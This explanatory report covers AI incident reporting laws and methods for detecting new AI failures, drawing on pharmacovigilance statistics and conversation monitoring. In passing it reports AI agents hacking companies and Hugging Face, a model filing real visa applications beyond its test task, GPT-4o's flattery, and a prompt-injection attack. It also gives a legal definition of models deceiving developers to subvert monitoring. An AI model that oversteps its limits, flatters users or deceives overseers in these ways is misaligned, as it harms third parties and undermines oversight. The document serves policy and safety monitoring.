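Two public collections try to cover AI failures of every kind. The AI Incident Database is a non-governmental project that accepts incident reports from anyone. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, runs the AI Incidents Monitor. According to Ezell and colleagues, both draw their incidents from news articles.

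The OECD defines an incident as an event in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction directly or indirectly harms people's health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. It calls an event that could plausibly lead to an incident a "hazard". The AI Incident Database sorts incidents by features such as the sector, the type of harm and whether the system was still in development. Its editors can also assign a technical cause based on public information. For example, they attributed a chatbot's offensive remarks about minorities to "distributional bias". An investigator with the developer's records might have found a more specific cause, such as a flaw in the instructions to the people who rated the chatbot's answers during training.

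Relying on the news has two drawbacks. News articles almost never include the transcript, the model version or the tool records, so readers can learn that something happened but rarely why. Journalists also choose stories that interest their readers, so they seldom report near misses, which are events that could have caused harm but did not. A near miss would still fit the OECD's definition of a hazard.

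Many events also reach the press late. Google's Gemini hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and Google told the public nearly two months later, when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment (Fischer and Presta, 2026, *AI Goes Off Script*). A database built from news could not include the event until someone published the story.

The databases are therefore a poor place to look for the first sign of a failure. They are more useful for checking whether anyone has described an odd case before.

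### What the law requires developers to report

Developers hold most of the missing details, and legislators have begun to require some of them to report incidents. California's SB 53, which took effect in 2026, covers developers of "frontier models", those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report a "critical safety incident". Under the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), this means any of four things:

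1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), or alters or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
2. A "catastrophic risk" materialises and causes harm. The law defines this as a risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over a billion dollars of property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.
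3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
4. A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour.

The developer must report the incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The statute applies the 24-hour rule only to incidents that already count as critical, although Fischer and Presta describe it as covering any accident with such a risk.

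The reports stay confidential, but the Office of Emergency Services must produce an anonymised summary for the legislature and the governor each year. The state's list of agency reports gives the first due date as 1 January 2027.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report "serious incidents" to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". These are incidents that lead to death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Non-binding guidance from the European Commission adds cybersecurity breaches. A voluntary code of practice sets deadlines for a first report, which range from two days for disrupted infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to health, with five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. According to Ezell and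 colleagues, the code's third draft also committed signatories to report the chain of events and a root cause analysis.

From the start of 2027, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 will give developers 72 hours to report an incident, a shorter deadline than California's. Fischer and Presta say that both laws use essentially California's definition of a reportable incident, so they will cover the same few incidents.

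No US federal law clearly requires developers to report this kind of incident. In October 2026, the White House's new task force, the Super Intelligence Force, said that AI developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. It then put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a disclosure process. A day later, three agencies published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), a set of ten practices for organisations that train or test advanced agents. Johnson (2026) stresses in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* that these practices are voluntary.

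The agencies define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that break limits set by its operator, even if no outsider is affected. A "control near-miss" is an event that did not become a control incident but carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

| | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act | US federal practices |
|---|---|---|---|
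| Trigger | Critical safety incident | Serious incident | Control incident or near miss |
| Deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the voluntary code | None that binds; the White House wants immediate disclosure |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, a suitable authority | AI Office | NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA |
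| Publicity | Exempt from records requests; anonymised annual summary | No duty to share lessons routinely with other developers | Practices recommend sharing information publicly |
| Is a harmless first instance reportable? | Only through the clause on deception | Probably not | Often, but voluntarily |

### A harmless first instance

The most valuable report for discovering new kinds of failure is often about one that has not yet hurt anyone. Anthropic disclosed such a failure in October 2026. It had asked a model under test to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it. Between May and August, the model filed 20 incomplete visa applications, and the department processed none of them.

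California's law would not have required Anthropic to report the episode, since nobody was harmed and the model apparently did not deceive Anthropic. The episode also doesn't fit any of the EU's types of serious harm. It does fit the federal definition of a control incident, but the federal practices are voluntary and were published only that month. Anthropic reported the episode to the government anyway.

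The federal definition also has gaps. It covers agents that overstep their limits, so it would not include GPT-4o's flattery, which broke no control. It also excludes actions an attacker caused by planting instructions, as with EchoLeak, even if the attack exposes a previously unknown weakness.

None of these AI rules requires a failure to be reported because it is new. In contrast, the US Food and Drug Administration sorts adverse drug events partly by whether they were unexpected. European drug companies must report serious suspected reactions within 15 days and non-serious ones within 90, so a mild but unfamiliar reaction still reaches the database.

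California law requires the reporting form to include the reasons the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, so someone who has seen a strange but so far harmless event has nothing to put in that field.

Deadlines also reduce delays less than they appear to, because they usually start when the developer discovers the incident. In the Philadelphia case, Anthropic notified the police in early October, more than two months after the false tip in July, and for most of that time it had not noticed the tip. A 72-hour rule would have shortened only the delay between Anthropic discovering the tip and notifying the police.

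### The Hugging Face threshold

The law's limits became a political issue after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state said the incident did not meet SB 53's threshold. The break-in killed and injured nobody, and there is no sign of damage anywhere near a billion dollars. Under the law's text, that leaves only the clause on deception, which has further conditions.

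State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Pho that Governor Gavin Newsom should have chosen Wiener's earlier, broader bill, which Newsom vetoed. OpenAI also asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

The law provides for an annual review of the definitions of "frontier developer" and "frontier model", but not of "critical safety incident". Changing that last definition would probably take new legislation. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, says California still has to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. In November the state released its next steps on mandatory safety standards, which the governor's office described as strengthening the existing framework.

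In Europe, OpenAI reported the break-in to the AI Office, although it is unclear whether the company had to. The office judged the disclosure insufficient and began to investigate.

### How wide the duty should be

In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues (2025) review reporting systems in health, transport and digital security. They recommend that governments at first require reports only of narrowly defined, severe events and rely on voluntary reports for the rest. They worry mainly that a broad duty to report would overwhelm an agency with trivial reports and make the real threats harder to find. They would review the criteria regularly and widen them if necessary.

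*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (2026), a brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI, recommends a wider reporting duty from the outset. Reports would be mandatory for near misses, as well as for incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. The brief notes that the public learned of the recent incidents from independent researchers, breached companies, government evaluators and the AI developers' own disclosures, even though several jurisdictions already had reporting requirements.

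The two proposals are fairly close, and differ mainly over near misses and whether developers will report them voluntarily. Gailmard and colleagues would include three kinds of severe event from the start: safety-critical failures, emergent malicious behaviour and security breaches. Such a duty would very likely have covered the Hugging Face break-in, so even their narrow version is broader than California's law.

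Companies' record of voluntary reporting is mixed so far. Anthropic disclosed the visa applications. But when OpenAI found that one of its agents had breached the statistics portal of Australia's Medicare, it waited a month and then emailed a general public inbox. It later apologised and admitted that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. Gailmard and colleagues themselves warn that voluntary systems suffer from under-reporting, even when they protect the people who report.

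A serious objection to mandatory near-miss reports is that they could overload the agency that receives them. Suppose a developer runs a million agent tasks a day and one in 10,000 includes a near miss, which makes 36,500 near misses a year. If an official spends an hour on each and works 1,600 hours a year, the agency needs 23 people for this developer alone.

The other objection is that companies would incriminate themselves by reporting. As Hoefer points out, a candid report sets out what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew, which is what a plaintiff or prosecutor wants. This worry became more concrete in November, when California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack, alleging a lack of safeguards (LAist, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*, 2026). The lawsuit is weak evidence that disclosure led to legal action, though,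 because Hugging Face had announced the attack before OpenAI disclosed its role. Developers have a much stronger incentive to stay silent about a near miss that only they can see, because reporting it creates evidence against them and no victim will complain if they don't.

GovAI proposes piloting safe harbours, which would give companies some legal protection for candid, early reports. Evidence from medicine only partly supports this. Gailmard and colleagues compared 11 American reporting systems, and four of them clearly protect at least some reporters from liability. Two of these, both for medical products, protect healthcare providers who report voluntarily, while manufacturers have to report without that protection. Drug companies therefore report without a safe harbour, but they mostly pass on what happened to patients elsewhere, whereas an AI developer would often be describing mistakes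 by its own staff. A reasonable compromise would be to stop regulators from using the report itself as evidence but let them prove the same facts in other ways.

GovAI also wants independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses, and rules about which data developers must preserve. Investigations depend on such preservation, as METR found when OpenAI had already cut off access to the main model involved. GovAI also asks for more reliable ways to tell whose agent did something, which would have helped the moderator of the German wiki. California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) mentions a new law for certifying independent organisations to review AI models for safety risks, though reviewing a model is different from investigating an incident.

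Developers could report near misses without overwhelming the agency by sending a short narrative the first time each kind occurs and only counts after that. The 36,500 near misses might then become 40 entries. But each developer decides what counts as a kind, and could file a new failure under an old heading by mistake. To guard against this, the agency could ask for the full narratives of 20 near misses chosen at random under each heading. If 5% of the near misses under a heading were really something new, the sample would have a 64% chance of including at least one of them.

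## Screening reports with statistics

European drug regulators collected nearly 1.8 million reports of suspected side effects in 2025, according to the European Medicines Agency's *2025 Annual Report on EudraVigilance* (2026). That is too many to read each one closely, so regulators use statistics to decide which reports to examine.

Their usual method, disproportionality analysis, compares the share of one product's reports that mention an event with the share for other products. An AI company or a government agency could do the same with complaints. An organisation that gets 50 complaints a week doesn't need statistics, because somebody can read them all.

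### The two-by-two table

Suppose a database holds 100,000 complaints about AI products, and 1,000 of them are about one shop's chatbot. Staff have coded each complaint by the event it describes. The code "false promise of a refund" appears in 12 of the complaints about this chatbot and in 60 of those about all other products.

| | Names the event | Names other events | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| This chatbot | a = 12 | b = 988 | 1,000 |
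| All other products | c = 60 | d = 98,940 | 99,000 |
| Total | 72 | 99,928 | 100,000 |

The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) is the event's share of this product's reports divided by its share of all other reports:

PRR = [a/(a + b)] / [c/(c + d)] = (12/1,000) / (60/99,000) = 19.8

A PRR of 1 would mean that false refund promises make up the same share of complaints about this chatbot as about other products. Here the share is almost twenty times as large. The table contains only complaints, not how many people used each product, so we can't conclude that the chatbot makes false promises twenty times as often.

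The reporting odds ratio (ROR) compares odds instead of shares:

ROR = (a/b) / (c/d) = (12/988) / (60/98,940) ≈ 20.0

For rare events the two measures are nearly equal. They separate when an event is common. If it made up half of one product's reports and a quarter of the others', the PRR would be 2 and the ROR would be 3. The Dutch drug safety centre uses the ROR, according to *The role of antipsychotics and other drugs on the development and progression* of a rare reaction called neuroleptic malignant syndrome. It flags a drug when the lower end of the 95% confidence interval is above 1. That interval is

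exp[ln(ROR) ± 1.96 √(1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d)]

which for the chatbot runs from 10.7 to 37.3.

The information component (IC) starts from the number of reports to expect if the product and the event had nothing to do with each other. This chatbot accounts for 1% of all complaints, so it should account for about 1% of the 72 complaints about refund promises, or 0.72. The IC is the base-2 logarithm of the observed number over the expected number, after adding 0.5 to each:

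IC = log₂[(12 + 0.5) / (0.72 + 0.5)] ≈ 3.36

An IC of 0 means that there are as many reports as expected, and each extra point means a doubling.

The added halves pull the estimate towards no effect when the counts are very low, as *Assessment of pancreatitis associated with tocilizumab use* explains. This correction, which statisticians call shrinkage, stops tiny counts from producing huge ratios. Suppose the chatbot has one report of some other event, and the expected number is 0.01. The raw ratio is 100, but shrinkage reduces it to 1.5/0.51, or about 3. Analysts usually flag a combination only if the lower end of the IC's 95% interval is above zero. The formula in *Cardiovascular toxicity profiles of immune checkpoint inhibitors with or without angiogenesis inhibitors*, a study of cancer drugs, gives a lower end of about 2.4 for the 12 refund complaints and about −2.2 for the single report.

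The best-known screening rule comes from Evans, Waller and Davis (2001), in *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation*. It flags a combination of product and event if there are at least three reports, the PRR is at least 2, and chi-squared is at least 4. Chi-squared measures how far the table is from what chance would produce if the product and the event were unrelated. With N for the total number of reports and a standard correction for small counts, it is

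χ² = N(|ad − bc| − N/2)² / [(a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)] ≈ 163

so the chatbot passes easily. Analysts still use this rule. *Quarterly persistence as a signal prioritization framework in FAERS* (2026) applied it to American drug reports from 2025, with the extra condition that the lower end of the ROR's interval had to be above 1.

### What the rule flags

Evans and colleagues tried their rule on the 15 newly marketed drugs with the most reports in the UK's national database of suspected drug reactions. It flagged 481 combinations of drug and event for the years 1996 to 1998. Of these, 70% were reactions doctors already knew about, and 13% were probably effects of the disease the drug was treating. The remaining 17%, or about 80 combinations, needed further evaluation.

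The 70% is reassuring because it means the rule finds real reactions. But it also means that anyone running a similar screen for AI needs a good list of known failures, or staff will spend most of their time rediscovering them. The 13% has a counterpart in AI, since a chatbot that gives debt advice will attract complaints from anxious people whether or not it made them anxious.

Even after this sorting, few leads are validated. In 2025 the European Medicines Agency reviewed in detail 1,201 potential signals from its database screening and other sources, such as medical journals. Its staff validated 33 of the signals that went on to the European safety committee that year, or about one for every 36 they reviewed. National regulators supplied another 27. About 85% of these 60 signals included evidence from the database, so the screening is useful, but most of the work is in the detailed review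 that follows.

The thresholds analysts set determine how much they have to read. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX Addendum I* (2017) says that this choice matters more than the choice of statistic. It recommends reducing false alarms by requiring more reports rather than a higher ratio, because a real harm can have a modest ratio. In the APPROVe trial, rofecoxib multiplied the rate of clotting events by about 1.9. A rule requiring a PRR of at least 2 could therefore have missed this harm even if doctors had reported every event.

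Screening a large database also produces false alarms by chance. If nothing is wrong, about 4.6% of combinations will have a chi-squared of 4 or more, and in roughly half of those the product will have more reports than expected. Screening 10,000 combinations could therefore produce about 230 false alarms, although the other two conditions remove some. *A Real-World Pharmacovigilance Analysis of the Safety Profiles Associated with Anti-MRSA Agents*, a study of antibiotics, added the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to limit them. This procedure ranks the results by how surprising they are and sets the cut-off so that, on average, no more than 5% of the flagged combinations are false alarms of this kind.

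### How a signal disappears

The refund example assumed that staff had a code for false refund promises. If nobody has described the failure yet, they have no such code and must use the ones they have. Suppose they file four of the 12 complaints under "wrong information", four under "unhelpful answer" and four under "billing problem". Each of these common categories already has 20 complaints about this chatbot and 2,000 among the 99,000 about other products. In each category the PRR is now

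(24/1,000) / (2,000/99,000) ≈ 1.2

and chi-squared is about 0.5. The rule flags nothing, although the customers and their complaints are the same as before.

Three complaints would have been enough under the right code, with a PRR of about 5 and a chi-squared of about 5.6. Under the wrong codes, each category would need 21 extra complaints before its PRR reached 2, so 63 customers would have to complain.

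Merging categories does not help here, because combining all three gives 72 complaints against 6,000, and the PRR is still 1.2. Merging helps when staff have scattered reports over several rare codes that mean nearly the same thing. Six near-synonyms with two complaints each would all fail the three-report minimum, but together they would have 12. The European Medicines Agency treats two codes as synonyms if someone reporting a single patient without a specialist's opinion could not be expected to choose between them. That test seems sensible for AI codes too.

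Looking for codes that occur together can also help. Suppose 1% of vaccine reports mention a blood clot and 1% mention a low platelet count. If the two were unrelated, about one report in 10,000 would mention both, so even a few such reports would stand out. This could reveal a new condition made up of familiar parts, if staff record every event in a report and not just the main one. The drawback is the number of comparisons, since a dictionary of 500 codes contains 124,750 pairs.

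Publicity can hide a signal even if the coding is perfect. Suppose the chatbot starts to flatter its users, the story spreads, and 9,000 people complain about flattery. The chatbot now has 10,000 complaints, and still only 12 are about refunds. The PRR for refund promises falls from 19.8 to 1.98, just below the threshold. The lower bound of the ROR's interval is 1.07, so a rule based only on that bound would still flag the refunds. This agrees with the European guideline, which reports that using the lower bound alone worked better than also requiring a minimum ratio.

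Disproportionality analysis is therefore good at linking a known kind of event to a product that nobody suspected, as with bowel obstruction and a rotavirus vaccine, but poor at finding an event that has no name. Once staff have recoded the old complaints, the PRR returns to 19.8, and the analysis can show which products have the problem.

### Testing reports as they arrive

An AI company would probably want to rerun its screen weekly or even daily, but ordinary significance tests are designed for a single look at the data. If an analyst runs a test with a 5% false alarm rate 50 times, at equal intervals, on reports that keep accumulating, the chance of at least one false alarm rises to about 32%. Sequential tests let analysts look after every report and still keep the overall chance of a false alarm below a limit they set in advance.

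In *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025) adapted such tests to reports from the public to find groups that suffer a particular harm more often than others. Suppose 10% of a chatbot's users write in Spanish, and the analyst wants an alarm if they send more than 20% of the complaints about refund promises, twice their share of users.

One of the tests works like a series of bets. The analyst starts with an imaginary £1. In a simplified version with a fixed stake, each complaint from a Spanish speaker multiplies the money by 1.8, and each complaint from anyone else multiplies it by 0.8. If Spanish speakers send exactly 20% of the complaints, the average multiplier is

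0.2 × 1.8 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 1

so the analyst cannot expect to make a profit. A theorem called Ville's inequality then guarantees that the money has at most a 10% chance of ever reaching £10, however often the analyst looks. If it does reach £10, either something unlikely has happened or Spanish speakers really do send more than 20% of the complaints.

If they in fact send half of the complaints, the money grows by 44% with every two complaints and passes £10 after about 13. Watching 29 groups at once makes it more likely that one will reach the target by chance, so the target rises to £290, which takes about 31 complaints. The actual test also adjusts its stake as reports come in.

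The researchers tried their tests on US reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. They replayed the reports in their original order, split people into 29 groups by age and sex, and took each group's share of vaccinated people from national figures. With the threshold at twice the expected share and a 10% limit on false alarms, the betting test flagged men aged 18 to 29 on 23 March 2021, after 61 reports, and boys aged 12 to 17 on 8 May, after 241 reports. With the threshold at three times the expected share, it flagged the young men on 5 April, after 80 reports. Studies published later in 2021 and in 2022 confirmed that young men were the most affected group.

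The comparison makes the test look somewhat better than it is, because the researchers knew to search for myocarditis. In March 2021, someone would first have had to suspect it, probably because of a few case reports. The test would then have quickly shown who was most at risk, so it helps with a known failure in an unknown setting.

Dai and colleagues show how to allow for the possibility that a group is over-represented because its members complain more readily. If a group sends at least β times its share of reports, and its members report a harm at most b times as readily as the average person, then they suffer the harm at least β/b times as often as average. For example, if Spanish speakers send 1.75 times their share of complaints and are at most 1.25 times as likely as average to complain about a given harm, their risk is at least 1.75/1.25, or 1.4 times the average. This method is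 difficult to apply because b is usually unknown.

The researchers simulated complaints from people who were refused mortgages by three large American lenders in 2019. They counted a refusal as harmful if the applicant had healthy finances, and varied how likely applicants with healthy and unhealthy finances were to complain. With a threshold of 1.2 times the expected share, the betting test flagged its first group after an average of 403 to 638 complaints. The flagged groups suffered harmful refusals at about 1.7 times the average rate, even when most complaints came from people with poor finances. With a threshold of 1.8, the test needed 4,600 to 16,400 complaints. The researchers therefore suggest starting with a low threshold and raising it later, which does not invalidate the test.

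An AI company could use model versions or customers' products in place of age groups, but it would still have to name the complaint in advance. Dai and colleagues hope for future methods that generate hypotheses as reports come in.

### Self-driving cars and the limits of news counts

These methods need many reports about each product and some measure of how much people use it, and public databases of AI incidents mostly lack both. A rise in reported incidents could mean that AI has become more dangerous, that people are using it more, or that journalists are paying more attention.

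Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, tried to separate these explanations with methods from epidemiology. Instead of estimating an exact risk, they assign each type of incident to one of six phases:

1. No evidenced occurrence: nobody has recorded an incident.
2. Rare occurrence: incidents are sporadic, and the rate is very low for the amount of use.
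3. Rapid expansion, unmitigated: incidents grow faster than use does.
4. Endemic, unmitigated: the rate has settled at a high level.
5. Endemic, mitigated: incidents continue at a lower rate and do less harm.
6. Rare, mitigated: incidents are infrequent and mild because controls work.

They make three corrections before assigning a phase. First, they correct for reporting delay by estimating how many recent incidents are not yet in the database. For example, if only 60% of incidents usually reach the database within a month, 12 recorded incidents from last month suggest about 20 real ones. Second, they divide by the amount of use (the exposure denominator), such as miles driven. Third, they adjust for media attention.

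Self-driving cars allow a rare check on this. California requires companies that test them on public roads to report collisions within ten days and miles driven each year. The researchers compared these records with 75 incidents from between July 2014 and February 2025 in the AI Incident Database, which relies heavily on news reports.

The two sources barely agreed. In the period that both cover, they gave the same phase in 15.3% of months, when chance alone would produce 9.7%. Cohen's kappa expresses this on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement:

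κ = (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) ≈ 0.062

Monthly counts from California's records and the news-based data had a correlation of 0.12. Allowing for late news coverage raised it only to 0.20. A statistical search for turning points found five in California's records, and only two of them appeared in the news-based data.

The two sources disagree partly because they count different things. California's records include minor bumps and show up to 22 collisions a month, while the database includes accidents from outside California and never has more than four incidents a month. But an analyst who has only the database faces the same problem, so the result is still a strong reason not to infer trends from news counts.

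Incidents took an average of 170 days to appear, although the fitted curve implies that half appeared within about 17 days. The correction for this delay relies on past incidents of the same type, so it cannot help with a new type of failure.

The raw number of incidents was flat between late 2020 and late 2024, while incidents per million miles driven appeared to fall. Abraham and colleagues infer that growth in driving, not growing danger, explains the number of incidents. The fall is less certain than the paper suggests, because it was not statistically significant (p = 0.27) and the data are also consistent with no change in the rate.

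People who read the incident reports did better than the statistics. They set aside Tesla's cars, which had human supervisors, and focused on California. They picked out three important dates: Waymo's first incident in February 2016, the arrival of its competitor Cruise in June 2022, and Cruise's exit after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in October 2023. The last two matched the start and end of the riskiest period in the data.

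The readers were apparently the researchers themselves, who had already seen California's records, so this was a demonstration rather than a blind test. They also detected changes in the number of cars on the road, which the researchers acknowledge are different from changes in how dangerous each car was. Still, reading the reports helped, because a monthly count of one is the same whether a car scratched a bumper or a company has just entered the market. Abraham and colleagues conclude that their framework should structure experts' judgement, not replace it.

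They also applied it to 296 deepfake incidents. No official record of deepfake use exists, so they estimated it by counting how many programmers had bookmarked eight deepfake tools on GitHub, a code-sharing site. They used Google searches for "deepfake" to measure public attention. With these adjustments, the estimated risk jumped in March 2022, about a year before the raw counts surged. The jump persisted under changes to many of the settings. But a programmer who bookmarks a tool may never make a deepfake with it, while someone else may make thousands. If bookmarks are a poor measure of use, the date could be wrong, and nobody has the records to check it.

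### What developers' usage data could add

Statistical screening of drug reports relies on stable products, agreed event codes and a wide range of products to compare, and AI mostly lacks all three. Outsiders also lack figures on how much most AI systems are used, a problem that drug screening was designed to work around. Developers' own records could fill some of these gaps.

Reports about a drug can accumulate for years because the tablet usually stays the same, while a developer may replace an AI model every few months. If 12 complaints are spread evenly over six versions, each version has two and the rule flags none of them. The developer can look up the version behind each complaint and screen at several levels, such as the version, the whole model family and the customer's product, which outsiders usually can't do. But finer divisions don't always help. The European guideline reports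 clear benefits from analysing subgroups separately in large databases, but warns that small databases may not see the same benefits.

AI failure reports lack agreed event codes, and usage data do little to fix this. Drug agencies in many countries use the same medical dictionary, while AI companies and incident databases each have their own categories. A shared dictionary would let an agency pool complaints from several companies.

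Exposure denominators are the missing data that developers could most easily supply. Drug agencies used disproportionality analysis to manage without them, comparing a product's reports with those of other products. But if a new model doubles the rate of every kind of failure, each kind keeps the same share of its complaints, and every PRR stays the same. A developer who knows the number of conversations would notice the increase at once. For example, if the old version had 50 complaints from 10 million conversations and the new one has 60 from 3 million, the rate has risen from 5 to 20 per million.

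Without these figures, outsiders can only track trends in what people talk about. Dai and colleagues' work on aggregated reporting cites an analysis of posts on a Reddit forum about ChatGPT. Posts about using it for therapy, companionship or emotional support appeared to grow substantially after GPT-4o came out in May 2024, and researchers could have spotted this almost immediately. But they could not have told from the posts how common such use was, or whether the new model had caused the growth. A developer could work out how common it was from its own logs. It could also publish weekly totals by version, language and type of use, which would give outsiders a denominator without revealing anyone's conversations.

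Drug agencies also compare each drug with thousands of others. The European guideline assumes that the comparison reports cover a diverse set of products, most of which have no link to the event. But a few chatbots receive most complaints about AI, and developers train them in similar ways. If 1% of the complaints about each of four chatbots concern false refund promises, each has a PRR of 1, so the screen doesn't flag the failure they share. Developers can partly make up for this by comparing businesses that use the same model. If 200 shops use it and one has nearly all the refund complaints, the problem is probably in that shop's instructions or tools.

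Monitoring use can also reveal changes before anyone complains. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) proposes a sequence of tests for AI systems that make medical predictions. Analysts first test whether the patients' data have changed since release. If so, they test whether the system's performance has fallen by more than a set amount, and then look for the patients most affected by the drop. The paper cites a review that found post-release surveillance plans for only 9% of the AI health tools registered with the US regulator.

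The check on incoming data needs no description of a failure, so it is unusually suitable for problems that nobody expected. However, it can show only that people are using the system differently, and the way people use a popular chatbot changes every week. Checking performance requires correct answers for comparison, which are often late, expensive or unavailable, even in medicine. The proposal also leaves out chatbots and other systems that generate text.

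Companies often give a new version to a small random group of users first. Comparing this group with the remaining users is the best comparison available to a developer, and drug agencies almost never have one like it. Suppose 5% of users get the new version, and over the next month the company receives 72 complaints about deleted files. If the versions were equally good, about 3.6 of these complaints should come from the new version. If 12 do, the probability of getting at least that many by chance is below one in 1,000. Publicity has little effect on this comparison because both groups read the same news, and random assignment makes them similar in most other ways.

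OpenAI ran a test of this kind before it released the flattering version of GPT-4o, but it looked at ratings and usage. Counting the problems that users described in their own words might have revealed more. Even then, a failure shared by the old and new versions would be equally common in both groups, so the company would have to find it by reading the complaints.

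## Searching stored conversations and agent logs

Complaints reveal only the failures that somebody notices. A developer can also search its stored transcripts, whether or not anyone has complained. Public health officials have tried something similar for more than twenty years by searching records that people create before a doctor makes a diagnosis.

### Detecting outbreaks without a diagnosis

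Epidemiologists call this method syndromic surveillance. New York City's health department built one of the best-known systems after the attacks of 2001. Every day, emergency departments send it each patient's complaint on arrival, such as "vomiting since last night". Software sorts the complaints into broad syndromes, such as fever or diarrhoea, and raises an alarm if a count is unusually high. In its first year the system covered 39 hospitals and about 75% of the city's emergency visits.

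Other systems track ambulance calls, school absences or pharmacy sales. When a parasite in Milwaukee's water made about 400,000 people ill in 1993, pharmacies ran short of diarrhoea remedies. But a discount on cough syrup can also raise sales enough to be mistaken for an epidemic.

These systems have to trade missed outbreaks against false alarms. Suppose a city's hospitals see 400 patients with diarrhoea on an average day. By chance alone, the count typically varies by about √400, or 20. If the alarm goes off at three times that variation, an outbreak has to bring in about 60 extra patients in a day to set it off. The health department could detect smaller clusters by watching each hospital separately, but checking more counts produces more false alarms. With four syndromes at 40 hospitals, it would check 160 counts a day, and a 1% chance of a false alarm in each would produce 1.6 false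 alarms a day on average.

New York's system had both problems. Between November 2001 and August 2004, it raised 98 citywide alarms for diarrhoea or vomiting, about three-quarters of them during the usual seasonal waves of stomach viruses. One alarm followed the blackout of August 2003, when people probably ate spoiled food. The system also raised 138 alarms for particular hospitals or neighbourhoods, but investigators found no outbreak behind any of them. In the same period, the department learned of 49 outbreaks of stomach illness in other ways, and the system had detected none of them at the time. Most people with food poisoning stay at home, and the others may go to different hospitals.

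Buckeridge and colleagues (2006) found a similar result in simulations of an anthrax attack. When they made the system sensitive enough to detect many of the outbreaks before doctors did, it produced frequent false alarms.

The record with new diseases is worse. In April 2009, New York learned of its first outbreak of a new H1N1 influenza when a school nurse phoned to report many feverish pupils. The CDC later concluded that COVID-19 had been too rare in the United States for emergency department data to reveal it until late February 2020, weeks after Chinese doctors had identified the disease.

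The same records are much more useful once someone has described the condition. In July 2019 doctors at a children's hospital in Wisconsin reported teenagers with severe lung damage who had all been vaping. CDC staff then searched emergency records that hospitals had already submitted and found that visits fitting this pattern had risen sharply in June.

### From transcripts to groups

In December 2024 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described Clio, an early system for finding patterns in chatbot conversations without having staff read them. A developer who wants to find new failures this way would go through six steps:

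1. Draw a random sample, such as a million of the week's conversations.
2. Have an AI model read each one and answer a few set questions, such as what the user wanted, leaving out names and other private details.
3. Group the summaries. Software converts each summary into a long list of numbers, so that summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers, and then sorts them around a chosen number of central points.
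4. Have a model read some summaries from each group, and some from neighbouring groups for contrast, and write a title and description.
5. Compare the groups with last week's, looking for new or growing ones.
6. Send the odd ones to people, who decide whether to investigate.

The refund chatbot's false promises could get lost at several of these steps. If the developer asks the model only what the user wanted, the summary will be "customer asks for a refund", which leaves out the promise. It would be better to ask what the chatbot told the customer to expect. Even then, the grouping software has to assign every summary to a group, so a dozen false promises may end up among thousands of ordinary refund conversations. The developer can partly fix this by also sending human reviewers the summaries that fit worst in their group.

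Privacy rules can also hide new failures, which usually affect few users at first. Clio hides groups that contain too few users, because describing a tiny group might identify someone. If a failure occurs in one conversation in 100,000, a sample of a million will contain about ten cases. With a minimum of 50 users per group, the developer would need a sample of at least five million before the group was likely to appear, even if the software grouped the cases perfectly.

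Anthropic tested Clio on nearly 20,000 artificial conversations whose topics it knew, and Clio recovered the mix of topics with 94% accuracy. The test shows that Clio describes common topics well, but gives little evidence about whether it would find a rare one. A more relevant result came from real use, when Clio revealed a network of accounts using similar prompts to write search engine spam. Each conversation looked harmless alone, so someone reading them one at a time would probably have missed the pattern. This was human misuse, not a model failure, but agents that coordinate with each other might leave a similar trace.

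Most of the later published work measures things researchers chose in advance. In 2025 OpenAI and outside economists used AI classifiers to sort more than a million ChatGPT conversations by purpose, without any person reading them. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) describes using a tool called Anthropic Insights to analyze 250,000 conversations from one week. About 0.51% of American conversations concerned elections or voting, and about 0.002% involved requests that broke the company's election rules.

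If all 250,000 conversations were American, 0.002% would be five conversations, which is enough for a rough estimate of something the company already knew to look for. But a failure that occurs in one conversation in a million would have only about a 22% chance of appearing in a sample this size.

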